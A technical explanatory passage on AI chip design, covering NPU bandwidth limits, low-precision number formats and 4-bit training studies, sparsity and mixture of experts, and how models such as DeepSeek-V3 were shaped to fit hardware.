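The risk of buying separate chips depends on how specialized they are. An operator who bought too many 8t chips could use them for decode and lose about a quarter of the speed. A decode chip that relies on SRAM has almost no other use because it holds so little data. Training a trillion-parameter model takes 16 TB for the weights and optimizer alone, which would fill the memory of 32,000 Groq chips. Separate training and serving chips like the TPU 8 pair therefore look like a safe purchase for any company that can keep both busy, and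 smaller companies can get the same benefit by renting each kind when they need it. SRAM-based decode chips are a much riskier purchase and make sense mainly where users will pay for speed.

### Neural processing units in phones and laptops

Personal devices need a different chip because their power is limited. Ma and Patterson estimate that one HBM4 memory stack uses about 40 W, while a phone can sustain only a few watts in total. Phones and most laptops use LPDDR memory instead. One 16 GB module draws about 3 W and supplies 51 GB/s, roughly 1/30 of the HBM4 stack's bandwidth.

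A personal device's neural processing unit (NPU) is a block of multiply-accumulate units inside the main processor, beside the CPU and GPU. All three share the same DRAM. The NPU uses less energy for matrix arithmetic than the CPU or GPU, so it is useful for recognizing speech and improving photos as well as for running language models.

A typical language model for a phone has about 3 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.5 GB. A phone has one user, so it can't spread the cost of reading the weights over a batch, and its limit is

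51 GB/s ÷ 1.5 GB per token = 34 tokens per second

before counting the KV cache. Newer phone memory at about 77 GB/s raises the limit to 51 tokens per second.

Manufacturers advertise NPUs by TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, usually for 8-bit integers. Microsoft requires at least 40 TOPS for its Copilot+ label on laptops. But each token of the 3-billion-parameter model takes 6 billion operations, so generating 34 tokens per second uses 0.2 TOPS, or half a percent of a 40-TOPS NPU's capacity. Storing the weights in 2 bits would double the limit of 34 tokens per second, while doubling the NPU's speed would not raise it.

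The companies' specifications for recent laptop chips show that TOPS is a poor guide to decode speed. The last column applies the same calculation to each chip's memory bandwidth.

| Chip | NPU speed (TOPS) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Decode limit, 3 billion 4-bit weights (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M5 | Not published | 153 | 102 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite | 80 | 152 | 101 |
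| Intel Core Ultra Series 3 | Up to 50 | Up to 154 | 102 |
| AMD Ryzen AI 400 | Up to 60 | Up to 137 | 91 |

Qualcomm's NPU is rated 60% faster than Intel's, but the two chips have practically the same limit. Apple rated the Neural Engine, its NPU, at 38 TOPS in the previous M4 chip but gave no figure for the M5's. It also added matrix units to the M5's GPU, so a figure for the NPU alone would leave out part of the chip's AI capacity.

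Results Apple published in 2024 provide a check on the calculation. On an iPhone 15 Pro, its model of about 3 billion parameters generated 30 tokens per second. The weights averaged 3.7 bits each and the phone's memory supplies about 51 GB/s, which limits generation to about 37 tokens per second. Apple's software therefore reached about 80% of the memory limit while using about 0.2 TOPS of the Neural Engine's 35.

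TOPS matters more for reading the prompt. Apple's model processed each prompt token in about 0.6 milliseconds, which works out to 10 TOPS. A faster NPU can start summarizing a long document sooner, even if it then generates the summary no faster. Software can also use idle arithmetic capacity during decode by having a small model draft several tokens, which the main model checks in a single pass over its weights.

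Raising the decode limit requires more bandwidth within the same few watts. Ma and Patterson think phones may be a better place than data centers for processing-in-memory, which puts small processors on the DRAM dies themselves. They estimate that it provides 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory. Software has to divide the model into pieces that each fit in a 32–64 MB memory bank and rarely exchange data, which is very hard for a large model with many users. But a 1.5 GB model would need only 24 to 47 pieces.

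## How few bits per number are enough

Using fewer bits per weight speeds up decoding on phones and GPUs, and low-precision arithmetic accounts for much of the speed that chip makers advertise. Developers mostly trained neural networks in 32 bits until about 2017, then moved to 16. Some of the largest recent models used 8 or even 4 bits for most of their arithmetic. Each reduction caused a new kind of failure that engineers had to work around before they could use the shorter numbers.

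### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base 2. One bit stores the sign, several bits store an exponent e, and the rest store the mantissa m, which holds the digits. With M mantissa bits, the value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(e − bias) × (1 + m / 2^M)

where the bias is a fixed number that makes negative exponents possible. When e is 0, the format drops the leading 1 and uses an exponent of 1 − bias, which gives it zero and a few very small values. The common 4-bit format has 2 exponent bits, 1 mantissa bit and a bias of 1, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Engineers call this layout E2M1.

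In the table, the last column gives the distance from 1 to the next larger number. TF32 is Nvidia's 19-bit tensor-core mode.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Smallest positive value | Largest value | Gap above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.4 × 10^−45 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.0000001 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 1.1 × 10^−41 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 6.0 × 10^−8 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
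| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 9.2 × 10^−41 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.008 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 0.000015 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.002 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP6 (E3M2) | 3 | 2 | 0.0625 | 28 | 0.25 |
| FP6 (E2M3) | 2 | 3 | 0.125 | 7.5 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| INT8 | – | – | 1 | 127 | 1 |

The gaps in a floating-point format grow with the size of the number, while INT8 has the same gap everywhere.

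A multiplier circuit works like long multiplication. It multiplies every bit of one mantissa by every bit of the other and adds up the results, so its area grows roughly with the square of the mantissa's length. An FP32 mantissa has 24 bits including the leading 1, so multiplying two of them takes 24² = 576 one-bit products. FP16 takes 121, BF16 64, E4M3 16 and FP4 4. Exponents take less area because the circuit only adds them.

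A whole chip gains much less than this, since the running sums usually stay at 32 bits. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Nvidia, 2025) lists matrix arithmetic on Nvidia's GB200 as twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and four times as fast at 4 bits, so speed times bit length, the basis of the US export-control score, is the same at all three. On the GB300, 4-bit arithmetic is six times as fast as 16-bit. The 6-bit formats run no faster than 8-bit ones on either system, so they save only memory.

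Shorter numbers also save bandwidth and energy. Patel and Singh estimate that reading 64 bits from DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for a floating-point operation on the chip. At the low end of that range, fetching a 16-bit weight takes 325 picojoules and a 4-bit weight 81. These estimates are for an older manufacturing process, but the fourfold saving does not depend on the process.

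### From 32 bits to 8

In training, the model's error is called the loss, and the backward pass computes a correction to each weight, called a gradient. Many gradients are tiny, and FP16 turns values with magnitudes below 2^−24 into zero. In an example from *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), about 5% of the weight gradients were that small.

The remedy was loss scaling. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, software multiplies the loss by a large factor such as 2^15 before the backward pass, which enlarges every gradient by the same factor. The software then divides the gradients by that factor before updating the weights. If a gradient overflows, it skips the update and lowers the factor. After enough updates without an overflow, it raises the factor again.

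Rounding caused a second failure. Near 1, FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged, however many times the software repeats the step. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, apply the updates to that copy and derive a 16-bit copy for each forward pass. In *Mixed Precision Training*, one network matched its 32-bit accuracy with a master copy but lost 80% of that accuracy without one.

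BF16 has the range of FP32, so it needs no loss scaling, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. However, its coarser steps lose small updates even more easily, so the master copy is still needed.

At 8 bits, developers choose between E4M3, which has finer steps, and E5M2, which has a wider range. Neither has enough range for unscaled data, so software multiplies each tensor (an array of numbers, such as a weight matrix) by a scale factor that makes its largest value fit. *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025) points out that one scale per tensor uses the format poorly when the values differ greatly in size.

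Patel and Singh report that language models with more than about 6.7 billion parameters develop outliers in their activations, the numbers that pass between layers. These outliers can be a hundred times as large as typical values. If the largest value in a tensor is 100, INT8 can represent values only in steps of 0.79, so values smaller than 0.39 in magnitude round to zero.

When each small group of numbers has its own scale, an outlier affects only the numbers in its group. DeepSeek-V3 used this method for most of its training arithmetic, with one scale for each 128 × 128 block of weights and one for each run of 128 activations. That made 8-bit training practical for a very large model.

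### Block scaling at 4 bits

4-bit formats can represent only eight magnitudes, so they need much smaller blocks. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses one 8-bit scale for each block of 32 numbers, and that scale must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores the scale in E4M3, which allows values between the powers of two.

Suppose a block contains 0.2, −0.8, 1.2, 3.4 and otherwise only zeros. The largest 4-bit value is 6, so the ideal scale is 3.4 / 6 = 0.567. The nearest scales MXFP4 allows are 0.5 and 1. With 0.5, the largest number would become 6.8, which exceeds 6, so software normally rounds the scale up to 1. NVFP4 allows 0.5625. The software divides each number by the scale and rounds the result to the nearest 4-bit value. Multiplying that value by the scale gives an approximation of the original number.

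| Original | MXFP4 stored (scale 1) | MXFP4 recovered | NVFP4 stored (scale 0.5625) | NVFP4 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| −0.8 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.84 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.13 |
| 3.4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.38 |

In this block, MXFP4 never uses the values 4 and 6. Its errors are 0.2 to 0.4, while NVFP4's are all below 0.1. Neither format works well when a block contains a large outlier. If the last number were 34 instead of 3.4, both would round the other three to zero. Smaller blocks help because fewer numbers share a block with each outlier.

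The scales take up space too. MXFP4 uses 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per value and NVFP4 uses 4 + 8/16 = 4.5. NVFP4 also needs one FP32 scale per tensor, because E4M3 scales cover a limited range, but this adds a negligible amount of space. At 4.5 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 39 GB. A Rubin GPU could then decode up to 488 tokens per second for one user, compared with 274 at 8 bits.

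The tensor core multiplies the 4-bit numbers within each pair of blocks, adds up the products and multiplies the sum by both scales:

block result = s_x × s_y × Σ x_k y_k

It then adds the block results in FP32.

### Nvidia's 4-bit training study

Rounding a finished model to 4 bits is easier than training a model in 4 bits, because rounding errors during training affect every later update. In September 2025 Nvidia reported training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with NVFP4, its 4-bit format. For comparison, it trained the same model in 8 bits, using DeepSeek's block sizes.

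The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run. The gap grew to slightly over 1.5% near the end, when Nvidia lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Benchmark scores differed in both directions:

| Benchmark group | 8-bit training | 4-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
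| Code | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |

Nvidia suspects that noise explains the lower coding score, but noise could equally explain the higher multilingual one. With one run of each kind, the benchmarks rule out a large loss of ability but can't show that the two models are equal.

The loss gap may also matter more than it appears. In a separate test on an 8-billion-parameter model, NVFP4 ended with a loss about 1.5% higher than BF16's, and MXFP4 with one about 2.5% higher. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. If extra tokens reduce NVFP4's loss at the same rate, matching BF16 would take about 60% more tokens, which would cancel much of the speed gained over 8-bit arithmetic.

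The study used four techniques to keep training stable. When Nvidia removed them one at a time from the 12-billion-parameter run, the loss got worse each time.

**High-precision layers.** Nvidia kept 16% of the linear layers (those that multiply by a weight matrix) in BF16, mostly at the end of the network. When every linear layer used 4 bits, training diverged (the loss rose and did not recover). On a 1.2-billion-parameter model, keeping the last four blocks of layers in BF16 prevented this, but keeping only the first four in BF16 did not.

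**Random Hadamard transforms** multiply the data by a matrix of positive and negative entries of equal size, which spreads an outlier over its neighbours. For example, a 4 × 4 transform turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). Applying matching transforms to both inputs of a matrix multiplication leaves the product unchanged. Nvidia uses 16 × 16 transforms with random sign changes, but only when computing weight gradients. Applying them to the other multiplications made the 1.2-billion-parameter model worse.

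If the closest available values are 0 and 0.5, rounding to the nearest one turns every gradient of 0.1 into 0. **Stochastic rounding** turns it into 0.5 with a probability of 20% and into 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.1. This helps with gradients because training adds up many of them. On weights or activations, the extra randomness made the smaller model diverge.

**Two-dimensional scaling.** The backward pass reads the weight matrix along its columns instead of its rows. If each 1 × 16 block had its own scale, a weight would fall in different blocks in the two passes and could round to different values. The backward pass would then compute gradients using slightly different weights from those in the forward pass. Using one scale for each 16 × 16 block gives each weight the same value in both passes.

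*Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2025), a study from the chip company Graphcore, gives some outside support for this choice of techniques. Across the thousands of combinations tested, the best balance of accuracy and overhead came from Hadamard transforms, tensor scaling and stochastic rounding.

Nvidia found that it could close the loss gap by switching to BF16 for the last 18% of training. Switching only the forward pass reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5% and put 6% of the total computation in higher precision.

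### Outliers and oscillating weights

*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the causes of the remaining gap by tracking outliers throughout training. Early on, these large values appear briefly in one channel (a fixed position in the list of activations) and then in another. Later they settle into a few "hot channels". The paper traces the outliers to parts of the network that amplify differences, such as the softmax step in attention.

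Because hot channels stay in place, software can search for them only occasionally and add back the rounding error for those channels alone. This correction and higher precision for a few sensitive operations together cut the gap to BF16 from 0.94% to 0.58% on a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

In *TetraJet-v2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify another cause. When a master weight lies close to the boundary between two 4-bit values, tiny updates make its rounded value jump back and forth. Their software detects such weights late in training and moves each one to the 4-bit value it currently rounds to. With this and better handling of outliers, they trained models with every linear layer in NVFP4 and roughly halved the gap to BF16.

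However, Dong and colleagues' largest model had 370 million parameters, and their main test stopped at 60 billion tokens. Small tests are a poor guide here. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. The ranking of the methods kept changing until well after 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first.

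Agrusa and colleagues combined the best techniques and kept the last 15% of the layers in BF16. After a trillion tokens, the gap to BF16 was under 1.2% on the 8-billion-parameter model and under 0.81% on the larger one. When they put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, training diverged after about 300 billion tokens, although a very similar method had worked on small models.

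### Large models trained at 4 bits

Nvidia has since used NVFP4 to train a much larger model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model of the same name, which has 550 billion parameters, uses 55 billion of them per token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. A full BF16 run for comparison would have been very expensive, so Nvidia instead copied the model at three points in training, trained each copy for another 74 billion tokens in BF16 and compared the copies with the 4-bit run. The average gap was below 0.4%, less than for Nvidia's smaller models.

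This method probably understates the total harm from 4-bit training, because each BF16 copy started with whatever damage 4-bit training had already done to the model. The result from the last starting point, at 16 trillion tokens, is also hard to interpret, because the gap shrank to 0.03% while both versions were diverging.

The run diverged twice. Nvidia traced the first failure, at about 8 trillion tokens, to adding up some gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. Part of the model contributed gradients at 5% of normal strength, and these were lost in the sum because BF16 has only 7 mantissa bits. Returning to FP32 fixed it. The second failure, at about 16 trillion tokens, is still unexplained. Switching everything to BF16 did not fix it, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not the immediate cause. Earlier rounding could still have left the model in an unstable state. Nvidia went back to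 an earlier copy of the model, started lowering the learning rate sooner and shortened the run.

A smaller model is the best evidence that high-precision layers are sometimes unnecessary. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports training it on about 4.5 trillion tokens with even the first and last layers in NVFP4, then finishing in BF16. The model's design keeps its internal vectors at a fixed magnitude, which may limit outliers.

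The 4-bit stage was only about 20% faster than BF16 would have been, even though 4-bit matrix arithmetic is at least four times as fast on Nvidia's chips. Faster multiplication doesn't reduce the time spent on attention, communication and conversion to 4 bits. Chen and colleagues report a much larger gain, 1.67 times the speed of 8-bit training, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the model and the software.

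### The case for stopping at 8 bits

Sceptics can first point out that much of a "4-bit" training run uses longer numbers. Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained with 16 of its 108 layers in higher precision, along with its attention projections and several other parts. If 15% of the matrix arithmetic stays at 16 bits and the rest becomes four times as fast, the arithmetic takes 0.15 + 0.85/4 = 0.36 of the original time, a speedup of 2.8 instead of 4. The 16-bit part then takes up 41% of the remaining time. The master weights and optimizer data also stay at 32 bits, so training needs almost as much memory as before.

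A more theoretical objection comes from scaling laws, formulas that predict loss from model size and training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models at different precisions. They found that rounding acts like a reduction in the number of parameters:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where N is the true number of parameters, P the bits per number and γ a constant fitted to the data. The cube appears because the model rounds its weights, activations and attention data. Since the cost of training is roughly proportional to P, fewer bits pay for a larger model or more data, but each parameter then contributes less. The best balance was 7 to 8 bits, whatever the budget. Below 4 bits, a model would have to be more than four times as large to reach the same loss.

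These results depend on the rounding method. Kumar and colleagues fitted their law to integer formats, and *QuEST* (2025) later moved the optimum to about 4 bits with better training techniques. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), based on 366 runs by researchers at Tencent and several universities, found the best precision to be between 4 and 8 bits. In that law, the harm from rounding is proportional to the logarithm of the block size, so reducing blocks from 32 numbers to 16 removes a fifth of the harm. The harm also grows with training data, and beyond some point more data makes a low-precision model worse. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model showed no sign of this when trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter.

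The strongest recent challenge comes from Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*. Their law is

L = (A (ρ_N N)^(−α) + B (ρ_D D)^(−β))^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

where D is the number of training tokens, ρ_N and ρ_D express the loss of effective parameters and data, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. The new terms, ε_f and ε_b, are errors from rounding in the forward and backward passes that neither a larger model nor more data removes.

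A simple example shows how such an error can persist. Suppose a weight should be 0.25 but can only round to 0 or 1, and the loss is the squared distance from 0.25. The gradient pushes the master weight up when the rounded weight is 0 and down three times as hard when it is 1, so the rounded weight repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0. The average loss over this cycle is 3/16, compared with 1/16 for a weight fixed at 0, and more training does not narrow the gap.

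As the budget grows, the other errors shrink and the permanent ones matter more, so the best precision rises. If 4-bit training is 3 times as fast as BF16 and 8-bit training is 1.8 times as fast, Kim and colleagues predict that the forward pass should switch to 8 bits at about 10^20 operations, and that both passes should use 8 bits by about 5 × 10^22. Training Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, far above both thresholds.

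But the largest experiment behind this law used only about 2 × 10^20 operations, so the second threshold is a 250-fold extrapolation. Nemotron's small gap also suggests that the permanent error is lower with Nvidia's mix of precisions than the law implies. Kim and colleagues' advice about where to use extra bits is better supported. On a 430-million-parameter model, 4-bit rounding raised the loss by 0.94–1.22% when applied only to the forward pass and by 0.32–0.72% when applied only to the backward pass, which agrees with what Nvidia found when it switched passes to BF16.

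FP32 is too imprecise for many scientific programs. It holds about 7 decimal digits, so adding 1 to 100 million leaves the number unchanged, and a simulation with millions of steps can accumulate serious errors. These programs use FP64 instead, which holds about 16 digits. Its 53-bit mantissa needs 2,809 one-bit products per multiplication, about 700 times as many as FP4, which is why Nvidia cut 64-bit hardware so sharply in the B300. Software can imitate FP64 by combining many low-precision multiplications, but this takes extra operations. The shift to lower precision works well for AI but has made GPUs less useful for scientific computing.

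### What would show that 4 bits is the floor

Good results at 4 bits can't show that 3 bits would fail. The clearest test would be to train the same model at 3, 4 and 8 bits, using the best known method for each and the same computing budget, which would include the layers kept at higher precision. The model would need at least several billion parameters and well over 300 billion tokens, because failures at 4 bits have appeared that late in training. If 3-bit training lost more accuracy than its extra speed could make up for, and that gap did not shrink in larger models, 4 bits would be the minimum for training. If the 8-bit model was the most accurate at large budgets, as Kim and colleagues predict, the minimum would be higher.

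*QuEST* comes closest to such a test, and it found 4 bits only slightly better than 3, on small models. The hardware gives a stronger reason to expect little from going below 4 bits. An FP4 multiplier already needs only four one-bit products, so the 32-bit adders and the circuits that deliver data take up a growing share of the area. A 3-bit format with NVFP4's scales would use 3.5 bits per value instead of 4.5, saving only 22% of the memory.

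That saving could still be worthwhile for decoding, where bandwidth is the limit and the chip can convert the weights to a longer format before multiplying. Patel and Singh report that existing methods can compress the weights of finished models to 3 or 4 bits with little loss of accuracy. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding after training does more damage to models trained on more data, so heavily trained models may tolerate this compression less well.

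## Whether chips should be shaped to particular models: sparsity and co-design

Low-precision arithmetic helps almost any neural network that tolerates rounding. Designers can specialize further by building circuits for one feature of current models, such as zeros among the weights or the transformer's attention step. Supporters point out that leading language models have similar structures and that companies spend enough running them to pay for dedicated chips. Critics worry that such chips will make it too expensive to try other kinds of models.

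### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) named the critics' argument in *The Hardware Lottery*. A research idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors handled matrix multiplication badly, and progress came only when researchers began using GPUs in the 2000s. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to classify pictures of cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

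Hooker fears that specialized accelerators will hide the next such idea. Capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that accelerators could also hold back text diffusion models, which refine many tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. That example is doubtful, because working on many tokens at once requires the large matrix multiplications that accelerators do best.

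Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The TPU's basic design survived the change from recurrent networks to transformers because both kinds of network consist mostly of matrix multiplication, which Hooker also considers a safe target for chip designers. Hooker's argument is stronger for ideas that need other kinds of computation, and for chips that are more specialized than a TPU.

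### Nvidia's 2:4 pattern

A matrix with many zeros is called sparse. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so a chip that skips zeros can save time and memory. Developers create the zeros by pruning, which usually means removing the smallest weights. But zeros in random places leave a tensor core with irregular work. Nvidia's compromise, introduced with Ampere in 2020, requires at least two zeros in every four consecutive weights. This is how it works on a row of eight:

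| Position in group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| After pruning | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Stored index | 00 | – | – | 11 | – | – | 10 | 11 |

The software keeps the two weights with the largest magnitude in each group. It drops −0.5 but keeps the smaller −0.3 because it must drop two weights from each group. The chip stores the four remaining weights, each with a 2-bit index for its position in the group. With 16-bit weights, the row takes up 72 bits instead of 128, a saving of 44%. With 8-bit weights, the saving is 38%.

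To multiply this row by eight inputs, x0 to x7, the tensor core uses the indices to select four of them and computes

0.8 x0 − 0.3 x3 + 0.9 x6 + 0.7 x7

This takes four MACs instead of eight. Every group takes the same number of MACs, so all the multipliers stay busy and the same hardware can process a row twice as long in the same time. That is why Nvidia's peak ratings double. Only one of the two matrices can be sparse.

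*Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra et al., 2021) recommends training a model normally, pruning it once, and then repeating the whole training run with the pruned weights held at zero. It reports that this preserved accuracy on a wide range of networks. For a large language model, a second full training run would be very expensive.

### Why few language models use 2:4

In 2026, the maintainers of vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used open-source programs for running and compressing language models, removed support for 2:4 sparsity because few people relied on it. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) offers a good explanation. A developer who wants to double the speed of 16-bit arithmetic can either prune the weights or switch to 8 bits, and switching works better. On three Nvidia GPUs, sparse 16-bit weights ran at 74–89% of the speed of ordinary 8-bit arithmetic,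 and in tests on two 8-billion-parameter models, they caused 5 to 16 times as much error.

Pruning does the same damage however precisely the chip stores the remaining weights. In the row above, the dropped weights account for 13% of the sum of the squared weights. The relative error is the square root of that share, or 36%. Qin found almost the same error for random numbers from a normal distribution, and compared it with rounding at equal storage cost, counting the indices and a shared scale:

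| Bits per original weight | Error with 2:4 pruning | Error with rounding alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 36.4% (8-bit values) | 5.5% (5-bit values) |
| 4.1 | 36.4% (6-bit values) | 11.7% (4-bit values) |
| 3.1 | 37.3% (4-bit values) | 27.4% (3-bit values) |

Sparsity becomes useful when the chip has no lower precision to switch to. The H100's tensor cores, for example, don't support precisions below 8 bits. Sparse-Llama is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was pruned and then retrained on 13 billion tokens. On the H100, adding 2:4 sparsity to its 8-bit weights made the whole model 27% faster at prefill and 18% faster at single-user decode, with no significant loss on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The retraining used less than a thousandth of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, so retraining can take far less compute than Mishra and colleagues' method.

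It is still easy to stop retraining too early. Qin retrained another copy on 1 billion tokens, and it predicted text about as well as Sparse-Llama but solved only half as many GSM8K problems. Results were worse on Blackwell, whose 4-bit hardware can drop weights only in adjacent pairs. After the same amount of retraining, the sparse model solved 13% of the problems, compared with 46% for the ordinary 4-bit model.

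The speed-up also depends on batch size. *SpenseGPT* (2026) measured gains of up to 2× on a B200 with large batches, but the sparse version was sometimes slower with small ones. *SlideSparse* (2026) found that 2:4 sparsity harmed the reasoning of the open model Qwen3, and that removing only a quarter of the weights gave better accuracy. Standard software runs no faster with a quarter of the weights removed, because it has to fill the zeros back in before multiplying.

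### Unstructured sparsity and mixture of experts

Unstructured sparsity, in which pruning can put zeros anywhere, lets developers remove many more weights. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work that shrank a network nearly 13-fold with no loss of accuracy. But the chip has to store a full position for each remaining weight. If the position takes 16 bits and the weight 8, sparse storage saves space only when more than two thirds of the weights are zero. GPUs may gain almost no speed, or even slow down, when 95% of the weights are zero.

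Cerebras argues that its wafer can use these scattered zeros. Each core has its own SRAM and can fetch weights one at a time instead of processing them in tiles, and it starts a multiplication only when a non-zero number arrives. The advertised peak is eight times the wafer's dense speed, which requires seven of every eight multiplications to involve a zero. Language models may lose too much accuracy at that level. In Qin's tests, removing half the weights in the 2:4 pattern without retraining cut Llama's GSM8K score from 55% to 3%. Unstructured pruning does less harm at the same level of sparsity, but Cerebras's peak requires far more zeros.

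Mixture of experts has been much more successful. It skips whole sub-networks, and the ones it runs use ordinary dense matrices that any accelerator can multiply efficiently. DeepSeek-V3 skips 94% of its weights for each token this way.

Skipping experts saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may need any of them. DeepSeek-V3 needs only as much arithmetic per token as a 37-billion-parameter model. But at 8 bits per weight it takes up 671 GB, so its weights alone need five H200s. Batching also becomes less effective. Each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that every token uses, so on average each of the 256 receives one token in 32. If an H200 needs 103 tokens per expert to keep its arithmetic units busy, the system has to process about 3,300 tokens at once.

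The data for those tokens also has to move between chips. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, about 7,000 numbers per token go to each of nine experts in every layer and as many come back from each, which adds up to about 190 KB per token per layer.

The trade is better on a personal computer, which has only one user and little or no traffic between chips. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V2, which uses 21 billion of its 236 billion weights per token, can generate nearly 20 tokens per second on a PC with an AI chip, while a dense 70-billion-parameter model typically generates fewer than 10. The PC must have enough memory for all 236 billion weights.

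### How models have adapted to chips

Patel and Singh describe how a model stores keys and values as a decision about memory bandwidth more than about modelling. In the original transformer, every attention head had its own keys and values. Multi-query attention made all the heads share one set, which greatly reduced the KV cache but somewhat reduced quality. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which small groups of heads share a set. For 4,096 tokens, Llama 2 7B needs 2.1 GB of cache because each head has its own keys and values, while the slightly larger Llama 3 8B needs only 0.54 GB with groups of four heads. DeepSeek's latent attention continues this trend by compressing the cache.

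Model designers also choose dimensions that fill the matrix units. Keys of length 80 would use only 63% of the rows in a 128 × 128 systolic array, so lengths of 128 are common. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Programmers often pad it to 50,304, a multiple of 128, by adding entries that never appear in text.

FlashAttention, a kernel that researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo published in 2022, adapts the software and leaves the model unchanged. A simple attention program computes a score for every pair of tokens, writes the scores to HBM and reads them back to apply softmax. At 16 bits each, the scores for 4,096 tokens take up 34 MB per head, about as much as all the SRAM in the H100's processing blocks. For 131,072 tokens, they take up 34 GB per head.

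FlashAttention never stores the full table. It loads keys and values into SRAM one block at a time and keeps three running results for each token: the highest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the weighted sum of the values (o). For a block with scores s_j and values v_j, it computes

m' = max(m, all s_j in the block)

ℓ' = e^(m − m') ℓ + Σ e^(s_j − m')

o' = e^(m − m') o + Σ e^(s_j − m') v_j

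The factor e^(m − m') corrects the earlier sums when a block contains a new highest score. After the last block, o / ℓ equals the simple program's result, apart from rounding. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) say in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* that such kernels improve both throughput and delay when memory is the bottleneck.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. NVLink bandwidth within each eight-GPU server was 400 GB/s, down from 900 on the H100. Zhao and colleagues explain how the slower links affected V3's design.

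During training, DeepSeek avoided splitting individual layers across GPUs, because the partial results would have overloaded the links. It scheduled the remaining transfers to overlap with arithmetic.

It also changed how the model chooses experts. Links within a server were still about four times as fast as the network between servers. DeepSeek therefore divided the 256 experts into eight groups of 32, put each group on one server and allowed each token to use experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then carries it to the right GPUs. The four-server limit halves the worst-case network traffic. The usual saving is probably smaller, about a quarter, because eight experts chosen at random would be on about 5.3 servers on average.

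V3 also learned to predict an extra token at each step, which it checks during its next pass over the weights. These predictions were right 80–90% of the time, which made generation 1.8 times as fast.

Some of the hardware's limits were harder to design around. Up to 20 of each GPU's 132 SMs moved data during training instead of multiplying. DeepSeek asked chip makers for a separate communication processor and a single network adapter for traffic within and between servers. It also wanted tensor cores that apply scale factors themselves, as Blackwell's already do, and that add up 8-bit products more precisely.

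DeepSeek's experiment with an 8-bit logarithmic format is a small example of the hardware lottery. When used to send activations between GPUs, the format gave better accuracy than standard 8-bit floating point. But the GPUs were slow at logarithms and exponentials, and converting the numbers could add 50–100% to the communication work, so DeepSeek dropped the idea.

### Chips built for one kind of model

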